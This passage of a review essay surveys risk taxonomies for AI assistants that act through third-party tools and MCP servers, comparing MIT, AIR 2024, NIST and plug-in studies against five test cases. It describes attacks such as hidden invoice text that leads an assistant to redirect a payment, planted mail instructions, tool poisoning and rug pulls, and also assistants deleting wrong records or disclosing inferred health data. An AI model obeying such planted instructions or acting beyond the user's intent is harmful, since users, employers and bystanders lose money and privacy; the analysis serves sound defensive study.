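# Risk taxonomies for AI systems that act through third-party tools and integrations

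## What a risk taxonomy classifies, and how an assistant acts through other companies' software

A risk taxonomy sorts what can go wrong with a system into defined categories, usually arranged in a hierarchy. Companies use taxonomies to decide what to test before a release, regulators use them to decide what to ask about, and researchers use them to sort incidents. Most of the early taxonomies for AI dealt with systems that produced text, so their categories mainly describe bad text, such as abuse, falsehoods or leaked personal data. Assistants built on the same language models now also send mail, move files, buy things and change records, mostly through other companies' software. How well the older categories fit these actions is an open question. It is hard to answer because the people who write taxonomies disagree, often without noticing, about what the categories should classify.

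### Harms, hazards and what lies between them

The basic vocabulary comes from risk assessment in other fields. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a taxonomy of the harms of synthetic speech, defines a harm as a negative outcome that brings loss or damage to people, a hazard as a source or situation that could lead to harm, and a risk as the likelihood and severity of harm for someone who encounters the hazard. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* also extends harm to organisations, societies and the environment. It uses "AI hazard" for an event that could have caused harm and "AI incident" for an event that did. The older sense of hazard, a source or situation, is more useful for sorting risks in advance because it covers a malicious document that is still unread in a mailbox.

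Two further terms describe what happens between hazard and harm. A mechanism, such as a wrong tool call or a planted instruction, is the way a risk turns into an event. A failure mode is a recurring pattern of faulty behaviour, whatever its cause, such as deleting more than the user asked for.

Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives by email with a line of white text on a white background, instructing any AI assistant that reads it to replace the supplier's bank details. The assistant makes the change, and the company pays 9,000 euros to a thief. A taxonomy could classify this theft by its cause ("prompt injection"), by what happened inside the system ("unauthorised access") or by its result ("financial loss"). If it contains all three entries, three analysts could file the theft under different headings and all be right, which makes any count of incidents by category arbitrary. The problem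 is worse for someone checking whether the list is complete, because a list containing only "financial loss" would in a sense cover the theft, but readers wouldn't learn from it that hidden text in an invoice can lead an assistant to redirect a payment.

Published lists have this problem. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) criticizes the AI Risk Repository for it. The repository is a large compilation of published AI risks with separate taxonomies for causes and subject areas, but some of the subject areas, such as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", are themselves causes. The paper proposes keeping separate lists of harms and risk sources.

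Hutiri and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with real events. They annotated 35 speech-generation incidents with categories from existing taxonomies but could not combine them into a workable scheme. For instance, one taxonomy tied impersonation to fraud, but people in the incidents also faked voices to troll or to sway elections. So they modelled pathways that connect whoever is responsible, the system, the specific harm and whoever suffers it.

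Categories in a taxonomy can overlap even when they are meant to be separate. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on tool-using AI, Dehghantanha (2026) divides attackers' goals into enablers, such as gaining extra privileges, and outcomes, such as data theft or fraud. "Integrity subversion", which means getting the system to break its rules, falls into both groups because it is sometimes the attacker's aim and sometimes only a step toward another goal.

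A mixed list can still be useful as a checklist before a launch, when an engineer may not care whether an entry is a cause or a result. The mixing becomes a problem when somebody compares two lists, uses one to count incidents, or claims that one covers a class of events.

### One tool call, from request to result

A tool is any function outside the model that an assistant can call to read data or change something. An integration is one or more tools that connect the assistant to another product or company. Many integrations use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling external tools. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server. For example, an office worker might type, "File Tuesday's lunch with Dana as an expense."

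The sentence goes to the application, which the assistant's developer built and the worker's employer configured. The application adds system instructions, which are standing text that sets out what the assistant may do. It often also adds other material that the user didn't type. Google's *Focus on Agents*, which maps an agent's parts and their risks, includes application state and the content of recently opened documents among these inputs.

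According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the assistant's client software requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it expects. The application places this material in the model's context, the text it works from. The provider of the expenses plug-in has therefore written part of the model's input, alongside the user's request.

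The model now picks a tool and writes the arguments, such as an amount, a date, and perhaps a note on who was at the table, but it does not execute anything. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application sends the model a request along with the available tools, receives a proposed call, runs its own code with the arguments, and sends the output back to the model. The developer can insert a check or ask the user before the code runs.

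The Model Context Protocol page recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the user the inputs before sending them to the server. The general principles of the preceding revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), are worded more strictly and require the application to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. It is uncertain how much protection this gives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, warns that some users will click through such prompts, which may leave only an illusion of oversight.

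The tool provider receives whatever the model puts in the arguments. If an expense note reads "lunch with Dana, first week back from sick leave", the expenses company now holds health information about Dana that it did not need. *ToolMinimize* (2026) treats such over-sharing by the model as the most pervasive of five privacy threats. Another is an operator whose tool works correctly but who keeps the data it legitimately receives, for profiling or resale. Even when every call is legitimate, an observer can infer a user's attributes from the trace of calls without seeing the conversation, according to *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026).

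The client also sends a credential, typically a token that the outside service accepts as proof that the client is authorised to act on the worker's account. The service can check whether the token is valid and what it permits, but not whether the user wanted this particular call. Delegated authority is the set of permissions and credentials that an assistant uses on behalf of a user or organisation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to act. An assistant with read-only access to the expenses ledger cannot delete a claim, even if faulty reasoning leads it to try.

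Credentials also affect how well anyone can later trace who made a request. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids "token passthrough", in which a server accepts a token without checking that it was meant for that server and forwards it to another service. The second service may then log the request under the wrong identity.

The plug-in creates the claim and may notify a manager. The claim is now in another company's database, and the assistant may not have a tool that can remove it. The server returns a result, the application adds it to the context, and the model reads it before deciding on the next step. Because the model reads the result, the Frontier Model Forum points out, a compromised tool can feed it malicious instructions as well as run malicious code.

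| Party | What it can usually see | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the answer, any confirmation prompts | What to ask, which integrations to connect, which calls to approve |
| Assistant's developer | The assembled context, proposed calls and results, as far as its systems log them | The model's training, the application's checks, how descriptions reach the model |
| Deploying organisation | Account settings and whatever logs it receives | Permissions, permitted integrations, monitoring |
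| Tool provider | The arguments, the credential, its own records | The tool's description and behaviour, what it retains, what it returns |
| Outsider affected | Usually nothing until the harm occurs | Nothing in the call itself |

The division varies with the product, and one company can hold several of these roles. The Frontier Model Forum lists a similar chain of developers, deployers, providers of tools and of the software around the model, third parties such as merchants, and users. Its chain assigns responsibility for security, so it leaves out Dana, who only appears in someone else's calendar. Hutiri and colleagues criticize taxonomies for this kind of omission, because they record what harm occurred but not who suffered it. In their example, callers use a synthetic voice to send armed police to the home of a stranger who never used the speech generator.

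### Permissions in the wrong hands

In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. It differs from direct injection, where the person typing supplies the malicious text. The attack works because the model receives the user's commands and the outside data together, without a reliable boundary between them.

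A confused deputy is a program misled into using its own legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. The thief with the doctored invoice could not log in to the company's payment records, but the assistant could, and it did what the thief wanted. Injection is one of the ways to confuse a deputy. Some people use "confused deputy" more narrowly.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a specific fault in granting access. A server that passes requests on to an outside service uses one fixed identity with that service for all its clients. The user has consented once, and a cookie in her browser records it. When she opens a link from an attacker, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the authorisation code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for access. The attack doesn't involve a language model misreading anything.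 Two frameworks can therefore both list "confused deputy" but use the term for failures with different fixes, one in the consent page and the other in how the assistant treats text from strangers. Matching the two entries by name would wrongly show the frameworks as agreeing.

### Five test cases

The cases below all concern one assistant with access to a worker's mail, calendar and file storage and to a third-party expenses plug-in. Source, mechanism, harm and injured party are in separate columns because most lists don't separate such things, although AgentDoG, a taxonomy with three dimensions, does. "Source" means the hazard, which is the person or situation that starts the trouble.

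| Case | Source | Mechanism | Harm | Injured party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful request | A dishonest user | The assistant obeys and files claims for dinners that never took place | Financial loss | The employer |
| 2. Misread request | An ambiguous instruction; nobody is hostile | The assistant uses valid permissions to delete records the user wanted to archive | Lost records, unpaid claims | The user and the employer |
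| 3. Planted instruction | The author of a document that arrives by mail | Indirect prompt injection: the assistant forwards private messages | Disclosure of correspondence | The user, the employer and the people who wrote to them |
| 4. Changed description | The plug-in's provider, after the user approved the tool | Tool poisoning: the new description leads the model to attach unrelated files to each claim | Disclosure of files | The user and the employer |
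| 5. Combined disclosure | Simultaneous access to several accounts; nobody is hostile and every tool works as specified | The model joins harmless details and puts the conclusion in a report | Loss of privacy | An outsider |

Case 1, in which a user asks for something bad and the system should refuse, is the closest to what text taxonomies already handle. It still changes somewhat when the system can act. A request to enter 80 euros for a client dinner looks ordinary, and whether it is fraudulent depends on what happened last Tuesday, which the model may have no way to check. Lists written for security teams may also treat such cases as outside their scope. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, distinguishes the security of benignly deployed agents from malicious people's use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

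Case 2 involves no adversary. It fits Google's category "accidental rogue actions", which Google illustrates with an agent that emails the wrong "Mike" and so shares private data. IMDA uses the term semantic misalignment for an incorrect interpretation of the user's intent. Google's parent category, "rogue actions", also includes malicious manipulation, so a reader could not tell from a report filed only under that category whether anyone attacked the system. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A filter for hostile text would not have protected the deleted records, but a confirmation prompt that listed them might have.

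Case 3 closely follows an example from the Frontier Model Forum, in which a message from an unknown sender contains instructions for a mail agent to collect and forward sensitive messages. Dehghantanha calls this adversary a malicious content provider and notes that they need not be a user of the system. The writer Simon Willison calls the conditions that make such theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A mailbox alone provides all three. Removing any one of them, for example by restricting outgoing mail to approved recipients, blocks this attack but makes the assistant less useful.

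Tool poisoning, the mechanism in case 4, means placing misleading instructions in a tool's description or output so that the assistant acts on them. The case differs from the others in its timing, because the user's approval was sensible when she gave it. The Model Context Protocol page allows a server's list of tools to change and recommends that the server notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. In the message flow on that page, the client then fetches the new list without involving the user, though a careful developer can add a step that asks for her approval again.

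Optional labels on the tools do not close the gap. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the standard's own blog, explains that servers can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but an untrusted server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. It also says that most clients treat installation as the signal of trust and draw no further distinctions. The source of the risk is also less certain than the table suggests. A well-meaning provider could trigger the same calls by rewriting a description badly. The mechanism would look similar, but it would be wrong to call the provider malicious.

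In a hypothetical example of case 5, the worker asks for a monthly expenses report with an explanation of each item. One expense the plug-in returns is a taxi fare to a street address. The calendar entry for that afternoon reads "drop D. off", and a mail signature identifies D. as Dana, a buyer at a client firm. A stored list of local health services shows that the address belongs to a cancer clinic. To explain the fare, the assistant writes that it was for taking Dana to the clinic, and it sends the report to the worker's manager.

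Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give this kind of disclosure an exact definition. Let I be a harmless instruction, o₁ to oₙ the results that the tools return, and S a conclusion that the task does not need. Their definition has three conditions:

- S is sensitive.
- No single result oᵢ, taken together with I, is enough to support S.
- Some set M of at least two results, taken together with I, does support S.

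Checking each tool's output separately will miss the problem, because it appears only when the outputs are combined. In the paper's example, a manager who sees a restaurant charge, a lunch appointment, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses together can infer that the user may be looking for another job.

Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 tasks of this form and ran six models on them. On average the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The experiment shows that current models will readily make the connection and write it down, with no attacker and no broken tool. The researchers do not present the 88.6% as an estimate of how often assistants leak in daily use, and it isn't one. The data were synthetic, and every result that a model needed for its task also carried a fragment of the secret. The sensitive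 conclusions also concerned the user, so although the definition applies unchanged to Dana, the leakage rate does not measure how models treat people in her position.

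## General taxonomies compiled from research, company policies and laws

Researchers or officials compile most general lists of AI risks by collecting papers, laws or company policies and sorting the risks they find there into categories. This method requires few resources compared with testing systems, and it can cover harms that nobody could reproduce in a laboratory, such as job losses. But it can only capture risks that the source documents mention, and many of those documents were written before assistants could send email or delete files.

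### From documents to categories

The largest of these compilations is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that produced 17,288 records. The researchers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learns from reviewers' choices which records are likely to be relevant and shows those first, and kept 43 documents. Later suggestions, mostly from experts, have brought the collection to 74 documents. The researchers took 1,725 risks from these, largely in the original wording.

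The team sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, which starts from a published taxonomy that already suits the material. Coders file a sample of risks under its headings, examine the ones that don't fit, change the headings to accommodate them, and repeat this until they can file everything relevant. This is faster than inventing categories from nothing, but the researchers acknowledge that the first taxonomy continues to influence how they see the other risks.

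*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) builds a taxonomy from eight government policies and 16 company policies, without starting from a framework. Its compilers read the policies line by line and avoided using language models because these might invent content. For example, one OpenAI policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a professional's review, while Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited unlicensed practice in a longer list of professions. The compilers merged the overlapping professions and kept accounting and government services as separate categories, since only Google mentioned them. Repeating this across all 24 documents gave 314 specific categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four.

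The contents of a compiled taxonomy depend on which documents are included. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that dealt with only one kind of risk, one industry or one very specific AI product. This rule would probably have excluded a paper solely about attacks through plug-ins, but they didn't apply it rigidly. They included a report on multi-agent risks that matches just one of their subdomains. AIR 2024 omits the policies of Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba as too general to add anything. It also omits the policies some companies use to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because the aim was to collect risks that companies legally prohibit.

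The risks in a compiled taxonomy also depend on the professions of the people who wrote its source documents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) extracted 2,863 distinct risks from model cards, the documentation that developers publish alongside their models, and compared them with an earlier version of the MIT repository and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical limits and bias, while researchers gave more room to governance and effects on society. Both groups gave little space to fraud and manipulation, though malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents. The incident database relies heavily on news reports and has its own slant, so it can't show which group is right about the real distribution of harm. Still, these differences make it hard to treat any one body of documents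 as a neutral sample.

Classifying risks also takes judgement. A single coder assigns each risk in the MIT repository to the most relevant subdomain, with discussion where needed, and the team has not formally tested whether independent users would choose the same one. In the closest thing to such a test, Rao and colleagues gave a language model the definitions of the repository's seven domains. Its classifications matched the manual coding 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches involved risks that plausibly fit two domains.

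### From generated text to "decisions and actions"

The MIT team's starting point for sorting risks by subject was a taxonomy from DeepMind. Weidinger and colleagues published a first version in 2021 and a revised one, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, in 2022. The later version has six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
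- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

It divides these into 20 subcategories, ten for observed risks and ten for anticipated ones. Nearly all concern how text affects its readers or how people might use it. An action taken through a tool fits only if it leads to one of the listed harms. False expense claims, for instance, could go under "facilitating fraud, scam, and targeted manipulation", but records deleted by mistake have no obvious place. This scope was reasonable for a 2021 taxonomy of language model risks.

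*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines an assistant by its function of planning and carrying out sequences of actions for a user. Its analysis has three main parts: value alignment, safety and misuse; the relationship between people and assistants; and effects on society.

Slattery and colleagues coded both works against the repository's current 24 subdomains. The 2022 taxonomy matches 13, none of which concerns attacks on the AI system or its failure at a task. The 2024 work matches 16, and its additions include security vulnerabilities, loss of human agency, dangerous capabilities, and lack of capability or robustness. A mistaken tool call fits best under the last of these.

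The repository's own categories changed in a similar way. When one of the researchers applied the 2022 taxonomy to 100 risks from the database, the most common risks it didn't cover were technical failures and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The team added a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", and a security subdomain alongside privacy. The other six domains still follow DeepMind's areas closely: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms.

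Some of the wording also became broader. DeepMind's "lower performance for some languages and social groups" became "unequal performance across groups", and the category's description now refers to the accuracy and effectiveness of "AI decisions and actions". The category would therefore cover an assistant that processes refunds less reliably for customers who write in Welsh, even if every sentence it wrote to them was correct.

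The subdomain for multi-agent risks was added later. It covers AI systems that interact and compete harmfully, collude or fail to coordinate. Only five of the 74 documents mention such risks. An assistant that calls an ordinary expenses tool would not fall under this subdomain, but it might if the tool contained its own agent.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced Version 4 in December 2025. It added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to more than 1,700 categories. The new frameworks include one for AI systems that carry out scientific experiments, so coverage of systems that act is slowly growing. A figure such as five documents out of 74 measures how much attention a risk has received, and the repository does not record how likely or severe any risk is.

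Risks from tool actions could fit several categories in the repository. The closest match is "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", whose longer description mentions the integration of external tools and APIs, which may be unreliable or vulnerable to an adversary's control. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" also covers people delegating decisions and actions to AI, but it focuses on the gradual loss of skill and independence. "Governance failure" includes the difficulty of deciding who is liable when a system causes damage. A single wrong deletion could therefore involve three domains, but the coding rule allows it to be assigned to only one.

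Beside this Domain Taxonomy stands a Causal Taxonomy, which Slattery and colleagues adapted from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It asks three questions about each risk:

- whether a human or an AI system caused it by a decision or action
- whether the result was intentional
- whether it occurs before or after deployment

Each question also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. Intentional human acts after deployment make up 18% of the risks, and unintentional AI acts after deployment another 14%. The second group covers no-adversary failures, in which an assistant does harm although nobody attacked it or asked for harm. The Causal Taxonomy therefore separates accidents from attacks better than most text-based lists do.

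The repository is less helpful for identifying which human was responsible, because a dishonest user, a stranger who plants instructions in a document and a plug-in provider who alters a tool's description all count as "human". It handles uncertain motives better. One of its source documents warns that external tools such as web APIs create trust and privacy problems, and the coders marked the intent as "other" because the text didn't specify it. That seems right for a tool whose provider might be malicious or merely careless.

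### Suppliers in NIST's profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to a separate category for other companies' software. Its Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1 (2024), is a companion to the institute's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The profile has twelve risk areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning confident false output
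- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

"Value chain and component integration" concerns third-party components that an organisation cannot properly trace and suppliers that it has not properly vetted. The expenses plug-in in the test cases is such a component. But NIST mainly means datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries, which a developer chooses while building a system. A user may connect a plug-in in seconds, long after that stage, and its provider may change it soon afterwards. Supplier vetting would help only if somebody repeated it when the tool changed.

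The NIST profile covers planted instructions under information security, where it discusses indirect prompt injection. This detail is easily lost when the profile is compiled into a larger list. Slattery and colleagues match the profile to ten of their subdomains, but not to "security vulnerabilities and attacks", probably because they assign each risk to only one category. NIST's information-security area also includes the use of AI for hacking, which their repository files under malicious use.

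### What companies forbid their users to do

AIR 2024 sorts its specific risk categories into four top-level groups: system and operational risks (38), content safety risks (79), societal risks (52), and legal and rights-related risks (145). The legal group is so large because AIR 2024 pairs every kind of privacy violation with every type of sensitive data (72 entries) and every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics (60 entries). Having more entries in one area therefore doesn't mean that the policies give it more weight.

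In AIR 2024, actions through tools belong mainly in the smallest group, which is divided into security and operational misuse. Security covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. Operational misuse covers "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", along with automated decision-making and advice in heavily regulated industries. The entries for autonomous operation mostly concern machinery and infrastructure, such as power grids and aircraft navigation, but they include a catch-all for other unauthorised actions on a user's behalf, which is the closest category for an office assistant that takes a wrong action.

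*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found that only six of 13 sets of company policies explicitly discussed autonomous unsafe operation, while more than ten mentioned each of the three security categories. Governments paid more attention to autonomy, and the EU, the United States and China all had provisions that the paper placed in this category.

Much of this gap exists because usage policies are part of the terms between a company and its customers. They therefore list things that customers must not do, such as asking for malware or fake reviews. Errors made by the system, such as misreading a user's instructions, don't fit in such a list. The policies may also leave users to bear the consequences. Chinese rules named the use of generative AI in automated control systems as a risk, but neither DeepSeek nor Baidu listed autonomous unsafe operation in the policies that the compilers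 examined. Their disclaimers instead stated that users would bear all the risks of using the service.

These omissions show that usage policies alone are a poor source for a list of failures that nobody requested. They are weak evidence that companies neglect those failures, because a company may deal with the same danger in its engineering, its security programme or its release policy, which AIR 2024 would not record. AIR 2024 also warns that the number of categories in a policy does not measure a company's safety work.

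The policies date from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer assistants could act in other companies' software. Companies also rewrite their policies often. OpenAI's 2024 policies, for example, covered system and operational risks more briefly than its 2023 version. The figure of six in 13 is therefore historical and does not describe how companies treat agents now.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark, takes its risk categories from AIR 2024. Current tests that rely on it therefore share the taxonomy's emphasis on content and prohibited uses, and they miss any risks that the older policies behind the taxonomy left out.

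### The five cases under MIT and AIR 2024

The test cases show what these differences mean in practice. On a plain reading of the definitions, they would be classified as follows.

| Case | MIT Domain Taxonomy | MIT Causal Taxonomy (all post-deployment) | AIR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful request | Precise: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Human, intentional | Precise: fraud, under deception |
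| 2. Misread request | Vague: lack of capability or robustness | AI, unintentional | Vague: autonomous unsafe operation of systems |
| 3. Planted instruction | Fairly precise: AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Human, intentional | None for the cause; privacy for the harm |
| 4. Changed description | Fairly precise: AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Human, intentional | None for the cause; privacy for the harm if the files contain personal data |
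| 5. Combined disclosure | Precise for the harm: privacy, including "correctly inferring" sensitive information | AI, unintentional | Precise for the harm: a privacy violation involving health data |

The fraudulent expenses are easy to classify under both taxonomies because the worker wants something he shouldn't have, and many of the source documents cover people with bad intentions.

These taxonomies fit the deleted records least well. MIT's "lack of capability or robustness" covers missing skills, unfamiliar conditions, disturbed inputs and design errors. It groups a model that misreads an X-ray with an assistant that misreads the word "archive", and the label does not show that the assistant had permission to destroy something. The catch-all in AIR 2024 is closer, but it concerns unauthorised actions. The user had authorised the assistant to delete records in general but did not want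 this particular deletion, so whether it counts as unauthorised depends on whether the word refers to the assistant's credentials or the user's wishes.

An analyst would classify the instruction planted in an email as a security attack under the MIT taxonomy. Its description of security attacks includes prompts crafted to make a model produce unsafe output, though it doesn't mention prompts that arrive indirectly through someone else's email. The security categories in AIR 2024 deal mostly with people who use a model to attack other systems, so they cover the planted instruction only if they are read broadly, with the assistant as the system under attack. Otherwise, an analyst could classify only the disclosure of private messages, without recording how it happened.

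The changed tool description fits MIT's reference to external tools under an adversary's control even better. But "post-deployment" covers the whole life of a product after release, so the category doesn't distinguish a plug-in that was malicious when the user approved it from one that became malicious later. Only the second case calls for a new check when a description changes.

The report about Dana's clinic visit fits an existing category surprisingly well, given that it involves several tools and no attacker. DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy already included the risk that a model might correctly infer sensitive information, and the MIT repository retained it. The category describes the harm but not the separate accounts that supplied the clues. A tester working from the category alone might check whether the model can guess a user's illness from a conversation, but not whether it can do so by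 combining a calendar with a taxi receipt.

### Whether broad categories last

One argument for leaving calendars, plug-ins and MCP servers out of general taxonomies is that products change every few months, so a list that named each new one would soon be useless. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) say that existing taxonomies quickly go out of date, and they cite a UN advisory body that called a list of AI risks "for all time" a "fool's errand". They designed their own taxonomy, which has nine top-level categories and 69 subcategories, to be extended as new uses appear.

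The history of DeepMind's taxonomy partly supports this reply, which works well for harms but rather badly for the mechanisms that cause them. All six of the taxonomy's areas remain in the MIT repository with modest changes of name, even though AI systems have changed a great deal. Most of them describe harms or the people who intend them, while the largest additions concerned technical failures and attacks on AI systems. People still lose money and privacy in familiar ways, but software can cause these losses in a growing number of ways.

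*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by contrast, argues for detailed categories because policies can seem to agree at the broad levels while differing on the specifics. For example, every set of company policies mentioned harassment, but no single company covered more than six of the 11 forms of harassment found across all of them.

Adding detail to a taxonomy doesn't by itself ensure that it covers risks from tool use. AIR 2024 has 314 entries but no clear place for an instruction hidden in an email, because its entries follow the wording of prohibitions. A more promising taxonomy would have a short, stable list of harms and a separate list of mechanisms that its maintainers update as products change. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* proposes a similar division between harms and risk sources. Such a taxonomy would need regular maintenance, which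 Abercrombie and colleagues note that existing taxonomies often don't receive.

How much the vagueness matters depends on who uses the list. A broad heading may be enough for a legislator deciding whether a law covers lost records. But Slattery and colleagues also recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. A product team could tick "lack of capability or robustness" after testing whether the assistant answers questions correctly, and release it without checking whether it asks for confirmation before deleting records.

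## What studies of plug-in and connector platforms found

Some taxonomies come from examining plug-ins and connectors. Researchers can read a tool's description, see what data it requests and often run it, so they can check whether a suspected problem exists in a product that people can install. They usually can't see who installed the tool or what happened afterward.

### ChatGPT's plug-ins in 2023

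OpenAI introduced plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023 so the chatbot could use other companies' services, such as flight search. A few months later, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner used the plug-in store to build a taxonomy of attacks (*LLM Platform Security*, 2023).

The researchers began with attacks found in earlier research on the web, phones and smart-home devices, and kept those that users, plug-ins or the platform could carry out. To find new attacks, they drew attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into ways of reaching it. They then compared this draft taxonomy with 268 plug-ins that were in the store on 6 June 2023, and a few later ones. For each plug-in, they read the specification of the data it expects and the manifest, a file with one description of the plug-in for the user and another for the model. If a plug-in looked capable of an attack, they installed it and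 tried it in ChatGPT. They revised the taxonomy whenever they found a new attack or learned that one they had imagined wasn't feasible.

The finished taxonomy sorts attacks by the two parties involved and then by the attacker's goal. The table shows the goals for which the researchers found at least two plug-ins with the necessary capability. A plug-in may count towards several goals, so the numbers don't add up to a total of risky plug-ins.

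| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plug-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in and user | Take over the user's machine | 2 |
| Plug-in and user | Take over the user's account with another service | 27 |
| Plug-in and user | Collect excessive data about the user | 35 |
| Plug-in and user | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| Plug-in and user | Refuse service | 2 |
| Plug-in and platform | Take over the platform or a session | 6 |
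| Plug-in and plug-in | Capture requests meant for another plug-in | 12 |
| Plug-in and plug-in | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Plug-in and plug-in | Influence requests to another plug-in | 2 |

Some of the risky plug-ins needed sensitive access to work. ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote servers, asked users for their passwords or private keys, and anyone who controlled the plug-in could have used these to take over the servers. Iqbal and colleagues recommended that platforms support such services through OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a service limited access without sharing their passwords.

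ChatGPT could also give a plug-in more personal information than its developer wanted. The developer of Magic, a plug-in that could arrange travel, had written that ChatGPT did not need to ask for personal information such as names or email addresses. But when the researchers mentioned a name, a date of birth and health issues and later asked for help with travel, ChatGPT sent these details to Magic.

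A plug-in's description could also change how ChatGPT behaved in general. AMZPRO, a plug-in for writing Amazon product descriptions, came with an instruction that ChatGPT always reply in English. Once a user enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plug-in. Expedia's description included an instruction to always use its plug-in for travel questions. ChatGPT then chose it over two other travel plug-ins the researchers had installed, without asking which one they preferred.

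Iqbal and colleagues mounted no attacks, and they warn that bugs or poorly designed interfaces could explain what they found. The counts in the table are therefore of opportunities for abuse. AMZPRO's developer may just have wanted product descriptions in English, but the example shows that a malicious developer could use the same route to control a session.

OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that users and plug-ins were at risk too. Part of this disagreement is about whose losses matter, and a taxonomy that names both parties makes that easier to see. Such a taxonomy also lets the researchers include attacks that a platform would be unlikely to list, such as the platform copying a plug-in's data or answering requests that users meant for the plug-in.

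Of the five test cases, the changed tool description fits this taxonomy best, because the researchers considered plug-ins that change their descriptions after the store has accepted them. Other cases fit badly. The taxonomy treats users as attackers only when they overload a plug-in, so it doesn't cover the worker who files false expense claims. The assistant deleted the records by mistake, not because of an attack, and Dana is not a user, a plug-in or a platform.

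### How one tool affects the others

OpenAI later turned plug-ins into Actions, which work similarly inside customised versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes it as the usual way to connect assistants to outside tools. In both designs, the model relies on the provider's description of a tool.

Tool poisoning exploits this reliance. Because the application can load the descriptions of all connected tools together, text from one can change how the assistant uses another. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists this as cross-server instruction override. Suppose the office worker adds a free currency converter whose description includes an instruction to send the converter every expense claim, with attachments, before filing. The assistant may comply even for claims that need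 no conversion. The expenses plug-in would work normally, and nothing unusual would appear in its logs.

Security researchers call a change to a tool after approval, as in case 4, a rug pull. This was already possible with ChatGPT plug-ins, since developers ran them on their own servers. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that the platform host the code instead, so that it could review every update. Microsoft recommends locking each tool definition to a specific version and watching for changes. That would catch a new description, but a remote server could start handling the data differently without changing its description.

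Over-broad data requests are harder to judge. A tool might ask for the user's whole message when a few keywords would be enough, and the model will often fill in whatever fields the tool defines. But a plug-in that turns conversations into PDF files does need the whole conversation. A reviewer would have to compare the request with what the tool does and ask what the provider does with the data.

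An attacker can cause all of these by compromising the tool supply chain, which means publishing or altering a component that other people build into their assistants. Dehghantanha distinguishes this attacker from one who takes over a service that an assistant already uses, such as an email account. Traditional supply-chain attacks deliver malicious code, but an attacker targeting an assistant can sometimes achieve the same result with a paragraph of ordinary English, which a virus scanner that only examines programs could miss.

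Researchers have also built taxonomies specifically for MCP. According to Padilla, one by Hou and colleagues includes tool poisoning, escalation of authority from one server to another, and misuse of standing permissions. Padilla's own tests follow a list of ten vulnerability classes, including missing authentication and untrustworthy dependencies. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes Song and colleagues' end-to-end study of four classes of attack, and other work in which researchers built malicious servers to test how assistants respond. Such experiments can show that an attack works, but not how common it is among public servers.

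### Measurements of MCP servers

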